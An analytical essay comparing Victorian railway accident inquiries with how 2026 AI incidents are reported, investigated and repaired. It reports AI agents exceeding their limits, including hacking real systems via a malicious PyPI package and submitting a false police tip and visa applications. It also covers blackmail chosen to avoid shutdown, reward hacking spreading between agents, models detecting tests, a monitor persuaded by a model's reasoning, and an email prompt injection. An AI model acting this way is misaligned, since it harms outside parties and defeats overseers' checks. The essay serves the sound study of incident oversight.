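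The list is therefore more useful for finding weaknesses than for predicting success. There is a historical reason to expect trouble if any of the seven conditions is missing, but having them all is only encouraging and does not guarantee success.

### Failures that had not happened yet

Accidents reveal little about failures that haven't happened yet, and a good safety record can be misleading. Adams thought the early railways had been astonishingly lucky. In April 1836 an axle broke on a Liverpool and Manchester train travelling at about 30 miles an hour, and the whole train went down a 20-foot embankment with the passengers locked inside. Nobody died, so anyone who judged the danger by the number of deaths would have learned nothing from the accident.

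An early accident on the same line had also foreshadowed Revere. In December 1832, a train ran into the back of another that was standing in thick fog at Rainhill station, killing one passenger. Adams called this almost an exact parallel to the Massachusetts disaster nearly 40 years later, apart from the number of deaths. Railways could have learned the lesson from the start, but the accident was too small for many people to look for it.

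Hindsight also makes causes seem more obvious than they were. It was easy to see why an automatic brake was better after Armagh, but wind was only one of many dangers an inspector might have worried about before the Tay Bridge fell. Investigators also saw only a sample of accidents. In 1874–78, by Adams's count, British inspectors looked into 755 of the 11,585 reported, or about one in 15.

Barker criticises rule books for mostly covering what staff should do if something fails in a way it has failed before. Some modern railways try to find dangers before anything fails. Germany's high-speed lines have a separate risk assessment for every 50 metres of track. Before Eurostar trains began running through the Channel Tunnel, tests suggested that a full-size windscreen could have a hypnotic effect on drivers at high speed, so the designers made it smaller.

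## Are AI incidents reported and independently investigated?

AI companies disclose some of their incidents in detail, but the main reporting laws don't require anyone outside the company to investigate. Those laws apply mostly when people are killed or injured, or when the damage is very large. In the incidents that caused the most concern in 2026, AI agents instead broke into other organisations' computers and sent false information to public bodies, often during tests. The public learned of many of these incidents because the companies chose to publish them.

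### What counts as an incident?

A railway collision is easy to recognise, and from 1871 British companies had to report any that involved a passenger train, even if nobody was hurt. AI has no event as easy to define. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions that regulators and researchers use, and finds that one of the main differences is whether they include near misses.

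The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, counts an event as an AI incident only if it leads to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. It uses a separate term, "AI hazard", for an event that could plausibly lead to such harm (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, 2025). The public AI Incident Database groups harm and "near harm" together.

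Incidents are also hard to count. Between May and August 2026, an AI model that Anthropic was testing sent 20 visa applications to the US State Department without permission. That could count as one incident, because a single model sent them all, or as 20. A regulator checking whether such failures were becoming more common would get very different answers from the two methods.

### The reporting laws

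California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It requires developers of frontier models to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without permission, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The Act reserves "catastrophic" for risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident.
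- The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

Only the last kind covers events in which nobody has yet been harmed. The first is narrow. If a thief copied one of the most capable models, the developer would have no duty to report it under this heading unless somebody got hurt.

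The developer must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but from 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary without names.

Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argue that how California applies the law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. The law has already influenced New York, whose RAISE Act uses the same four kinds of incident. An earlier version of the RAISE Act would have tied reporting to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The Paypers, a trade news site, reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that from 1 January 2027, developers with more than $500 million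 in annual revenue will have 72 hours to report an incident. New York will therefore receive reports of the same kinds of incident sooner than California will.

The European Union's AI Act requires two groups to report serious incidents. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", must report to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Providers of high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or in medical devices, must report to national regulators. They have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents.

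The Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition is broader than California's because it has no threshold of 50 people or $1 billion, but it leaves out near misses.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, delayed the high-risk rules but not the main duties for general-purpose models. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026).

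| | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | EU, general-purpose models | EU, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office | National regulators |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay | 2, 10 or 15 days |
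| Near misses | Only some deception by a model | Only some deception by a model | No | No |
| Outside investigation required | No | No | No | No; the provider must investigate |
| What the public sees | Yearly summary without names | Yearly report from the office | No duty to publish each report | No duty to publish each report |

An incident in 2026 exposed gaps in both reporting and investigation. AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports that California officials said the incident did not meet the state's reporting threshold. OpenAI did notify the European authorities, but European law did not require an independent investigation. According to GovAI, the limited, voluntary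 investigations that followed produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered.

Reporting deadlines also matter less than they seem to, because they run from when the company learns of an incident rather than when it happens. A company that seldom searches its records could meet every deadline while its incidents went unnoticed for months.

Automatic monitoring doesn't solve this problem. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. They also point out that some harm is too widely spread for a developer to see, so developers can learn of it only from the people affected.

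### What the public databases miss

Several organisations collect AI incidents without any legal power to demand them. The three best known differ in what they record and how they find it:

| Database | What it records | Main sources |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment | Submissions from the public |
| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | Harm of the kinds in the OECD's definition | Established news media |
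| AIAAIC Repository | Sudden events that become public and cause, or could cause, harm | Submissions from the public |

All three databases depend mainly on incidents becoming public. A customer insulted by a chatbot can post the conversation online, but a mistake inside a company's testing system is much less likely to come out. If the affected organisation doesn't notice the mistake and the company doesn't disclose it, the databases can't record it.

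The entries also lack the evidence an investigator would want most. Ezell and colleagues explain that voluntary databases usually leave out sensitive material, such as an agent's browsing history or its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works). A news story may show that an agent deleted a file but not what instructions it had received or what it was trying to do.

The entries are also hard to combine. The AI Incident Database offers several systems for classifying incidents by cause or type of harm, but nobody has applied any of them to the whole collection. Galton could count the recurring kinds of railway collision because inspectors had examined each collision and written comparable reports. A researcher using today's databases can find examples of a recurring failure, but the number found depends partly on which incidents journalists thought were interesting enough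 to report.

### From a July tip to an October report

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had set it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), a blog post that quotes the company's account, reports that the model was told not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but was not told to avoid submitting forms.

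It reached a police page with a form for tips and wrote that it remembered seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

The visa applications came from a different test. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that instead.

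| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | The test model submits one visa application |
| 18 July | Claude Haiku 4.5 submits the false tip |
| August | The test model submits 19 more visa applications |
| Late September | Anthropic discovers the incidents |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the Philadelphia police |
| 8 October | Anthropic tells the State Department |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report |

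Anthropic told Philadelphia police about a fake murder tip 81 days after its AI model sent it to them. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised the company for the delay, which they put at two months. Most of that time passed before Anthropic knew what had happened. It told the police within about two weeks of finding out, so faster reporting alone would have shortened the delay only slightly.

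Anthropic's own account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), groups the behaviour into four types. Models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get round limits on a web tool. The company said the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact". It did not name the organisations involved, partly because they had asked it not to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

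Outsiders could check some of this. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police found the tip in the website's records and confirmed that it was marked as spam and never forwarded for investigation. In *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) report that a State Department official told them the number of visa applications and said that the department had processed none of them and that nobody had compromised its systems.

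But only Anthropic had the full record of what its staff had told the models and what the models had done. The police could confirm that they had received a false tip, but they could not tell whether the same test had sent others elsewhere.

The company stopped giving models live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour. It also began changing its training. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, responded by announcing that companies must report incidents immediately and repair the harm, and that this was "not optional". The task force mentioned a memorandum of understanding with the leading companies but no Act of Congress, and it named no penalty for failing to report.

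A few days later the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a process for reporting incidents to the federal government. Three federal agencies then published voluntary guidance for companies on preparing for and responding to incidents.

The incident didn't fit the state definitions because nobody died or was injured, the damage was trivial, and Anthropic has not described the models as deceiving it in a way that increased the risk of catastrophe. California's law therefore probably did not require a report, and New York's wouldn't have either if it had been in force. Anthropic disclosed the incident anyway, but the public can't count on every developer to do the same.

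### Who investigates?

The best recent example of an outside investigation came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI tested whether Claude Mythos 5 could retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. In nine of 43 attempts, the model went beyond the limits of the exercise and affected real people and organisations. AISI reported this on 4 August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared on 23 October alongside an independent report on the same events.

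Two organisations had therefore examined the incident, and readers could compare their conclusions. AISI doesn't answer to Anthropic, but it was examining a test it had run itself. It had deliberately given the model internet access, as it normally did at the time. Yolland's position at the Tay Bridge inquiry was similar. An investigator with no part in the test might have looked harder at how AISI set it up.

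In most other cases the developer has investigated itself. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. The tests should have run without internet access, but Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left them connected. Two of the organisations had not noticed the access.

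Anthropic had found these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with the research group METR, staff found a set that the search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January. METR's planned review had therefore helped uncover an incident before METR had read anything.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much larger search that followed. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no other cases as serious as the first four. Using a model was sensible because people could not have read that many transcripts. But a model therefore helped decide whether closely related models had misbehaved, and outsiders had to trust both the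 method and Anthropic's judgement of what was serious. The company announced this result on 9 September, and found the visa applications and the false tip later that month. It considers those much less severe, so they are consistent with the earlier announcement.

Outside reviewers have had to accept the developer's terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's opinion of part of Anthropic's report on its own risks. They relied solely on that report. Anthropic had the right to remove passages from their review or stop its publication. It did neither, and they say they kept all their conclusions and made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments. They expect different terms in future, because Anthropic has since announced fuller access for independent evaluators.

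Reviewers of AI incidents are in a much weaker position than a Victorian railway inspector, though there is no reason to doubt their honesty. At Howden, Smith gathered his own evidence instead of working from a summary by the railway company, and the company couldn't stop the Board of Trade from publishing his findings. A reviewer of an AI incident needs the transcripts, the model's instructions and details of the test. Only the developer has all of these, and it usually decides how much to hand over.

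### Do companies learn from each other's incidents?

There is good evidence that AI companies sometimes report incidents. Anthropic searched its cybersecurity tests, without an order from a regulator, because OpenAI had disclosed that its own models had reached real systems. Anthropic found three incidents that had gone unnoticed. In September, according to Fortune, OpenAI published six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour by its models.

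These accounts often appear quickly. Anthropic published its report on the false tip about two weeks after discovering it, and Victorian inspectors often took longer to publish theirs. RAIB took 20 months to report on Talerddig, but it had to establish the facts independently.

These reports come out quickly, but the companies decide what to include. Anthropic left out the names of the affected organisations and some technical details. It had a fair reason, since a description of how an AI agent got into a server might help an attacker do the same. The Victorians seldom had this worry, because a report on badly set points didn't help anyone wreck another train. But another AI developer may need the missing details to find out whether its own models would behave the same way.

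The laws add little to this exchange. California's yearly summary will leave out names and combine incidents, so it may show that a kind of failure is common but not how it happened. Hoefer argues that AI harms will be easier to deal with if people share a factual record. Railways got something close to that when the 1871 Act required the Board of Trade to publish each inspector's report, but AI has no equivalent.

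Antitrust law could be another obstacle, since it restricts agreements between competitors. In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had illegally agreed to slow AI development by supporting a slowdown in public (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI said safety work didn't need to wait for one.

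In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' answers to a question it had asked them. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

The antitrust risk depends on what the companies share. Rivals that agree to delay their products reduce competition, even if they do it for safety. A company that publishes how its agent escaped from a test makes no agreement with its rivals, and customers and regulators can read the account too. Antitrust law is therefore a poor excuse for keeping an incident secret. It is a more serious concern if companies want to meet privately and decide together how to respond to a shared danger. Lawyers may still advise silence in doubtful cases, so guidance from regulators would help.

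### What makes companies act?

Fines under the state laws are small. The maximum is $1 million per violation in California and $1 million for a first violation in New York. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million fine would be less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for any of them. The fines mainly punish companies for failing to publish or report required information, or for breaking their own safety rules. A company that follows its rules and reports an incident properly may owe nothing, even if the incident was easily avoidable.

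The European Commission can impose much larger penalties. Since August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission may soon use these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. In October, the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contained and tested their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, 2026). The formal investigations would be the closest yet to compulsory outside inquiries into frontier AI incidents. But some lawyers argue that the Act exempts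 research, and so doesn't cover tests of models before release.

The Commission's plans may also lead companies to disclose less. Both developers attracted attention partly because they had published what went wrong, so a less open company might decide it is safer to say nothing. In November the Super Intelligence Force tried to reduce this risk in the United States by urging federal agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news summary on a software company's website.

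Parliament faced the same problem in 1842 and kept the railways' accident returns out of court, but an injured passenger could still sue and prove the case with other evidence. If regulators instead forgive the incident itself, companies will have less reason to hide incidents but also less reason to prevent them.

Lawsuits have so far put pressure on the industry as a whole rather than on the companies responsible for particular incidents. In November 2026 a group of nonprofits sued five AI developers in California to stop them from developing more advanced models. *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the case relies on the state's laws against unfair business practices. The effect will be enormous if the suit succeeds, but it gives companies little reason to fix any particular fault because it doesn't seek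 compensation for a specific failure.

Customers probably don't put much pressure on AI developers either. Passengers killed in railway accidents had bought tickets from the railway company, and their families could sue it. In several AI incidents in 2026, the victims were outsiders, such as a police force, a government department and a rival technology company. A false tip sent to somebody else gives a business that pays for the developer's AI agent little direct reason to change supplier. Anthropic filed to sell its shares to the public less than three weeks after disclosing the tip, so the episode evidently didn't deter it from approaching investors.

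Publicity has had more effect. Within a day of Anthropic's report, the White House had taken up the issue and news organisations around the world were covering it. Publicity can make a company act quickly, but the incidents that get the most attention aren't necessarily the most dangerous. A made-up murder tip is a better story than a model exploiting a flaw in an obscure server, though the server incident may matter more for safety. Adams noticed the same pattern on the railways, where spectacular crashes, unlike the deaths of brakemen, led to reforms.

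Illinois has passed the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors may find incidents that a company has missed or chosen not to report. But an audit is not an accident inquiry, and months could pass before an auditor looked at a serious incident.

Rubenstein (2026) argues in *The Myth of Inevitability* that states have a political opening and a moral duty to protect their citizens if Congress doesn't act. So far, states have used that opening to demand information. Like the Board of Trade after the 1873 Act, they have more power to make companies disclose information than to make them change their practices.

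### A verdict on the four conditions

Reporting is only partly in place. The state laws set the reporting threshold so high that they would not cover most of the incidents people learned from in 2026. Voluntary disclosure has filled part of the gap, but it depends on what each company looks for and decides to publish.

Independent investigation is the weakest of the four. AI is behind even the railways of 1840, when the Board of Trade sent its own inspector to investigate the accident at Howden. AISI has shown that a government body can investigate an AI incident well, but it had the evidence because the incident happened in its own test, which will rarely be the case.

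AI incident findings are shared better than they are checked. Sharing worked as intended when OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to find incidents it would otherwise have missed. But companies write the accounts themselves and can leave out whatever they choose.

AI developers face real but uneven pressure to act. It comes mainly from publicity and the prospect of stricter laws, as it did for British railways in the 1870s. Only the European Commission can now impose a fine big enough to matter to a large developer. If it opens the investigations that Bloomberg reported, they will show whether it can also obtain the evidence.

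## Can the causes of AI incidents be found and repaired in time?

Investigators can usually establish what an AI agent did and which mistake let it do harm, but explaining why the model behaved as it did is much harder. A developer can repair every copy of a model it hosts at once, whereas railway remedies took decades to spread. It is harder to show that the repair works outside the test, and to show it before a more capable model arrives. AI incidents have done limited damage so far, though researchers disagree about whether that will last.

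### What investigators can recover

A Victorian inspector had to rely on what witnesses told him. An AI agent can leave a written record of everything it read and did. Ezell and colleagues divide the evidence an investigator needs into three groups:

- Activity logs record the agent's instructions, the material it read, its written reasoning and each action it took.
- System documentation covers the exact version of the model, how the developer trained it and what had recently changed. With access to the model and its settings, an investigator can also try to repeat the run.
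- Tool information covers what the agent could do with its browser, accounts or other software, and any errors they produced.

They also distinguish three kinds of cause. System factors come from how the developer built the agent, including its training data and standing instructions. Contextual factors come from the particular task, such as an unclear request or a web page containing hidden malicious instructions. Cognitive errors occur as the agent works, when it overlooks something, misunderstands it, chooses badly or carries out a sound plan badly. "Cognitive error" describes only visible behaviour and does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

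A cognitive error is the cause closest to the harm, but it arises from the other two kinds of cause. An inquiry that ends at "the model misunderstood" therefore stops too early, as one that ended at "the signalman was careless" would have at Clayton Tunnel.

Without the full record, an investigator may not even be able to identify the error. In 2025 researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Ezell and colleagues could suggest causes of all three kinds from public information. But they couldn't tell whether the model had mistaken the hidden text for a user's request or had recognised it as malicious and followed it anyway, and those two faults may need different repairs.

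Records of an incident can also be deleted before anyone investigates. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept users' inputs and the model's outputs for 30 days by default, and approved customers could arrange for the company to store nothing. The false tip to the Philadelphia police went unnoticed for more than two months. It came from Anthropic's own testing, and the record survived. If a customer's agent had sent the tip, the record might have been gone by then.

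Groups of agents are harder still to investigate. Sidhu and colleagues warn that the memory systems such agents use may not preserve enough information to trace an incident. Near misses give AI developers a more plentiful source of lessons than railway inspectors had. Mature high-risk industries monitor near misses routinely, but the paper finds no widely adopted system for collecting them in AI.

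### Running an incident again

Hutchinson repeated the Armagh journey once, but an AI developer can restart a model from any point in its record, change a single line and run it many times. Anthropic did this after its models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests.

The case that worried the company most involved Claude Mythos 5. In an exercise, the model had to break into a fictional company's system and retrieve a hidden piece of information. It was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

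The model read that someone at the fictional company regularly installed a certain software package. Nobody had registered the package's name on PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from. After a long struggle to open an account, the model uploaded a malicious package under that name to the real PyPI. Fifteen real systems installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new packages, but one leaked its login details, and the model used them to enter a live database.

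In July Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because its models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it thought this explanation too generous. Its experiments on Mythos 5 included these:

| What the investigators did | What happened |
|---|---|
| Showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own | The copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so about 1 per cent of the time. |
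| Added signs that the internet was real, just before the model committed to its plan | It said the target might be real in about 88 per cent of runs, up from 11, but went ahead in about 45 per cent either way. |
| Added a line stating outright that the server was live on the public internet | It never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22 per cent of runs it looked for a simulated one. |
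| Reminded the model to stay within its task | It stopped in 90 per cent of runs if the reminder came last, but in only 40 per cent if the reminder came three turns earlier. |

Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue, and that it was reckless in pursuing its task. The last experiment suggests that the model's recent activity could outweigh an instruction within a few steps.

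Reruns can also show that a good outcome was lucky. In another of the incidents, an unreleased model broke into unrelated organisations' systems, then recognised a real company's name and stopped. When Anthropic restarted it from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of runs. Railway inspectors could not rerun a near miss to find out how often the driver would have braked in time.

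But the reruns differ from the original incidents. In the longer reruns, a Claude model simulated the replies that real computers would have sent. The reruns also started partway through, so some of the bad behaviour may merely have continued what was already in the record. Other models graded most of the answers because people could not read them all, and Anthropic warns that the graders may have made mistakes.

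Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript so others could check its analysis. It also gave METR wide access to its records and staff for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks.

### Why did the model do it?

Anthropic believes that none of these incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. That practical cause is clear, but it does not explain why a model that could recognise real systems kept attacking them.

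Anthropic searched its training data and its earlier models, back to the Claude 4 series, and found no single root cause for the biased reasoning. The behavior appeared during training but did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the training did not directly reward it. OpenAI had a similar difficulty in April 2025, when an update made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. According to Ezell and colleagues, the company thought that several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own might have caused the problem in combination.

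A model's written reasoning can mislead, even though it is the obvious place to look for an explanation. When investigators asked Mythos 5 whether it might be doing real harm, 13 per cent of its answers acknowledged the possibility. The figure rose to 27 per cent when they described the question as a private note that operators wouldn't read.

Anthropic also used interpretability tools, which are meant to translate a model's internal activity into words. For 234 actions, Mythos 5 had written that its surroundings were simulated. In 44 of those actions, the tools' output contained signs that it was treating its surroundings as real. But the tools' explanations are sometimes made up, and Anthropic considers this evidence weak.

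Written reasoning may also become less useful. Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's investigators said they trusted written reasoning and follow-up answers more than their other methods, so they are losing some of their best evidence as the models improve.

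Hutchinson could explain the Armagh accident directly from how the brakes worked. Investigators of AI incidents can usually establish only that a model behaves badly in a certain share of runs under certain conditions. That can be enough to recommend a remedy. The railway inspectors never discovered why signalmen forget trains, but they knew it sometimes happened and recommended equipment that made forgetting less dangerous.

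### Can training remove the fault?

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for every user at once, whereas British railways took almost 30 years to fit the block system to most of their double track. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) appeared only a month after the company disclosed its first three incidents. By then the company had tightened its monitoring, strengthened its test environments and set new requirements for outside partners.

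This advantage does not extend to downloadable models, because anyone can keep using a faulty version after its developer publishes a corrected one. Central control also spreads mistakes. For example, GPT-4o's flattery reached the public through an update that OpenAI had meant as an improvement.

The best evidence on whether retraining works comes from Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*. Anthropic had earlier found that models from several companies sometimes chose blackmail or other serious wrongdoing in fictional dilemmas, for example to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training, then tested it on scenarios that offered a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. A token in this table is a word or part of a word:

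| Extra training | Amount of text | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22 per cent |
| Examples of an AI refusing to do wrong in similar scenarios | 30 million tokens | 15 per cent |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasoned about its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3 per cent |
| More examples of the same kind | 85 million tokens | About 1 per cent |
| Examples of an AI advising users on the users' own ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1 per cent |

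The advice examples resembled the test least, but training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much text written to imitate the test. The model trained on them also did best on a broader assessment of misbehaviour. Training on imitations of the test reduced misbehaviour on the test but not on separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes a fault harder to detect without doing much to remove it.

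A released model had the same weakness. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on imitation scenarios, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations very different from those scenarios, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the broader methods. Similarly, a railway company that rebuilt only the junction where people had died might have left the same danger at its other junctions.

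Some of the better methods also had lasting effects. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Anthropic's written principles for Claude, and the improvement persisted through a later round of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. But that round used only exercises meant to make the model less harmful. The researchers do not claim that their methods would prevent reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is graded to get a good score, if the training itself encouraged it.

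Seven months later Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the May results, which showed that some training carries over to new situations, but it suggests that developers can't yet count on training to do so.

### Cheating that spreads

Most of these tests examine a model working alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied what happens when agents can see each other's work. Its 17 experiments used about 20,000 agents and six frontier models. The agents had to solve programming problems with one faulty automatic test that correct code failed. An agent could report the fault, submit honest code that failed, or break its instructions by writing code that simply produced the answer the test expected.

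In one experiment with an OpenAI model, 7 per cent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. All the agents used the same model and had the same instructions, which forbade the cheat.

In one experiment, catching cheats did not stop other AI agents from copying them. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record copied the approach. Seventy per cent of agents cheated on a new problem if they had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32 per cent if they had not.

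Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and he planted one cheating agent in each network. The share of agents cheating rose from 11 per cent in the next round to 30 per cent three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

The cheating did not always spread. On the networks' second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. When a fresh agent took over a new problem with only its predecessor's notes, it was not much more likely to cheat if the predecessor had seen a cheat than if it had not. Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after one warning and two after a second.

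Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This makes it unlikely that all models inevitably cheat, though Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats much more often than an OpenAI model did.

Vaid's results weaken any evidence of repair that comes only from testing agents working alone. A developer could correct a fault, confirm that it had almost disappeared, and then see it return once agents began sharing their work. To rule that out, the developer would have to test agents in groups that include a few that misbehave. However, Vaid did not test a repair, and all his tasks were programming problems.

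### Barriers outside the model

Interlocking improved safety without making signalmen more careful. The nearest equivalents for AI are safeguards that don't depend on the model behaving well, such as running a test without internet access or blocking a dangerous command before a computer carries it out.

Anthropic checked whether its existing and new barriers would have caught its incidents. Its new monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the kind of behaviour seen in those incidents. The filters it supplies with Claude Fable 5 would have stopped all three incidents it examined in depth.

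Another new system, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had argued repeatedly that its surroundings were simulated, and its persistence led the monitor to accept the argument. A safeguard that relies on the model's own account can fail for the same reason the model does.

Physical separation is more dependable, but somebody has to check that it is there. In Anthropic's four incidents, nobody had.

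### When a model recognises the test

To show that a repair works, a developer normally repeats the test that the model failed. Even a perfect score is weaker evidence if the model can detect that it is being tested, because the model may still have the fault but behave well when it detects a test.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) discusses Anthropic's alignment testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to zero, but the model often recognised such tests. When researchers altered its internal activity to suppress that recognition and tested it again, some of the misbehaviour came back.

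Tests can greatly understate how often a model misbehaves if the model recognises them as tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 per cent of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 95 tests out of 100, the measured rate will be 1 per cent. If the next model recognises 99 out of 100, the measured rate will fall to 0.2 per cent, although nobody has repaired the fault.

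The Mythos 5 incident shows the opposite danger, that a model may mistake the real world for a test and do things it would otherwise refuse to do. When Anthropic simulated the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30 per cent. The newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Their lower rate is encouraging, but the experiment can't show how often they would mistake the real internet for a simulation.

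Railway inspectors had a milder version of this problem at the Tay Bridge, where workmen had tightened the bracing before the test. A more careful inspection would have found out more about the bridge's strength, whereas a more capable AI model may be better at detecting that it is being inspected. More realistic tests help, but a completely realistic test of a cyberattack would put other people's computers at risk.

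The tests can also miss a fault because nobody thought to look for it. Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within its permitted limits, but it has since added one.

### How fast is the target moving?

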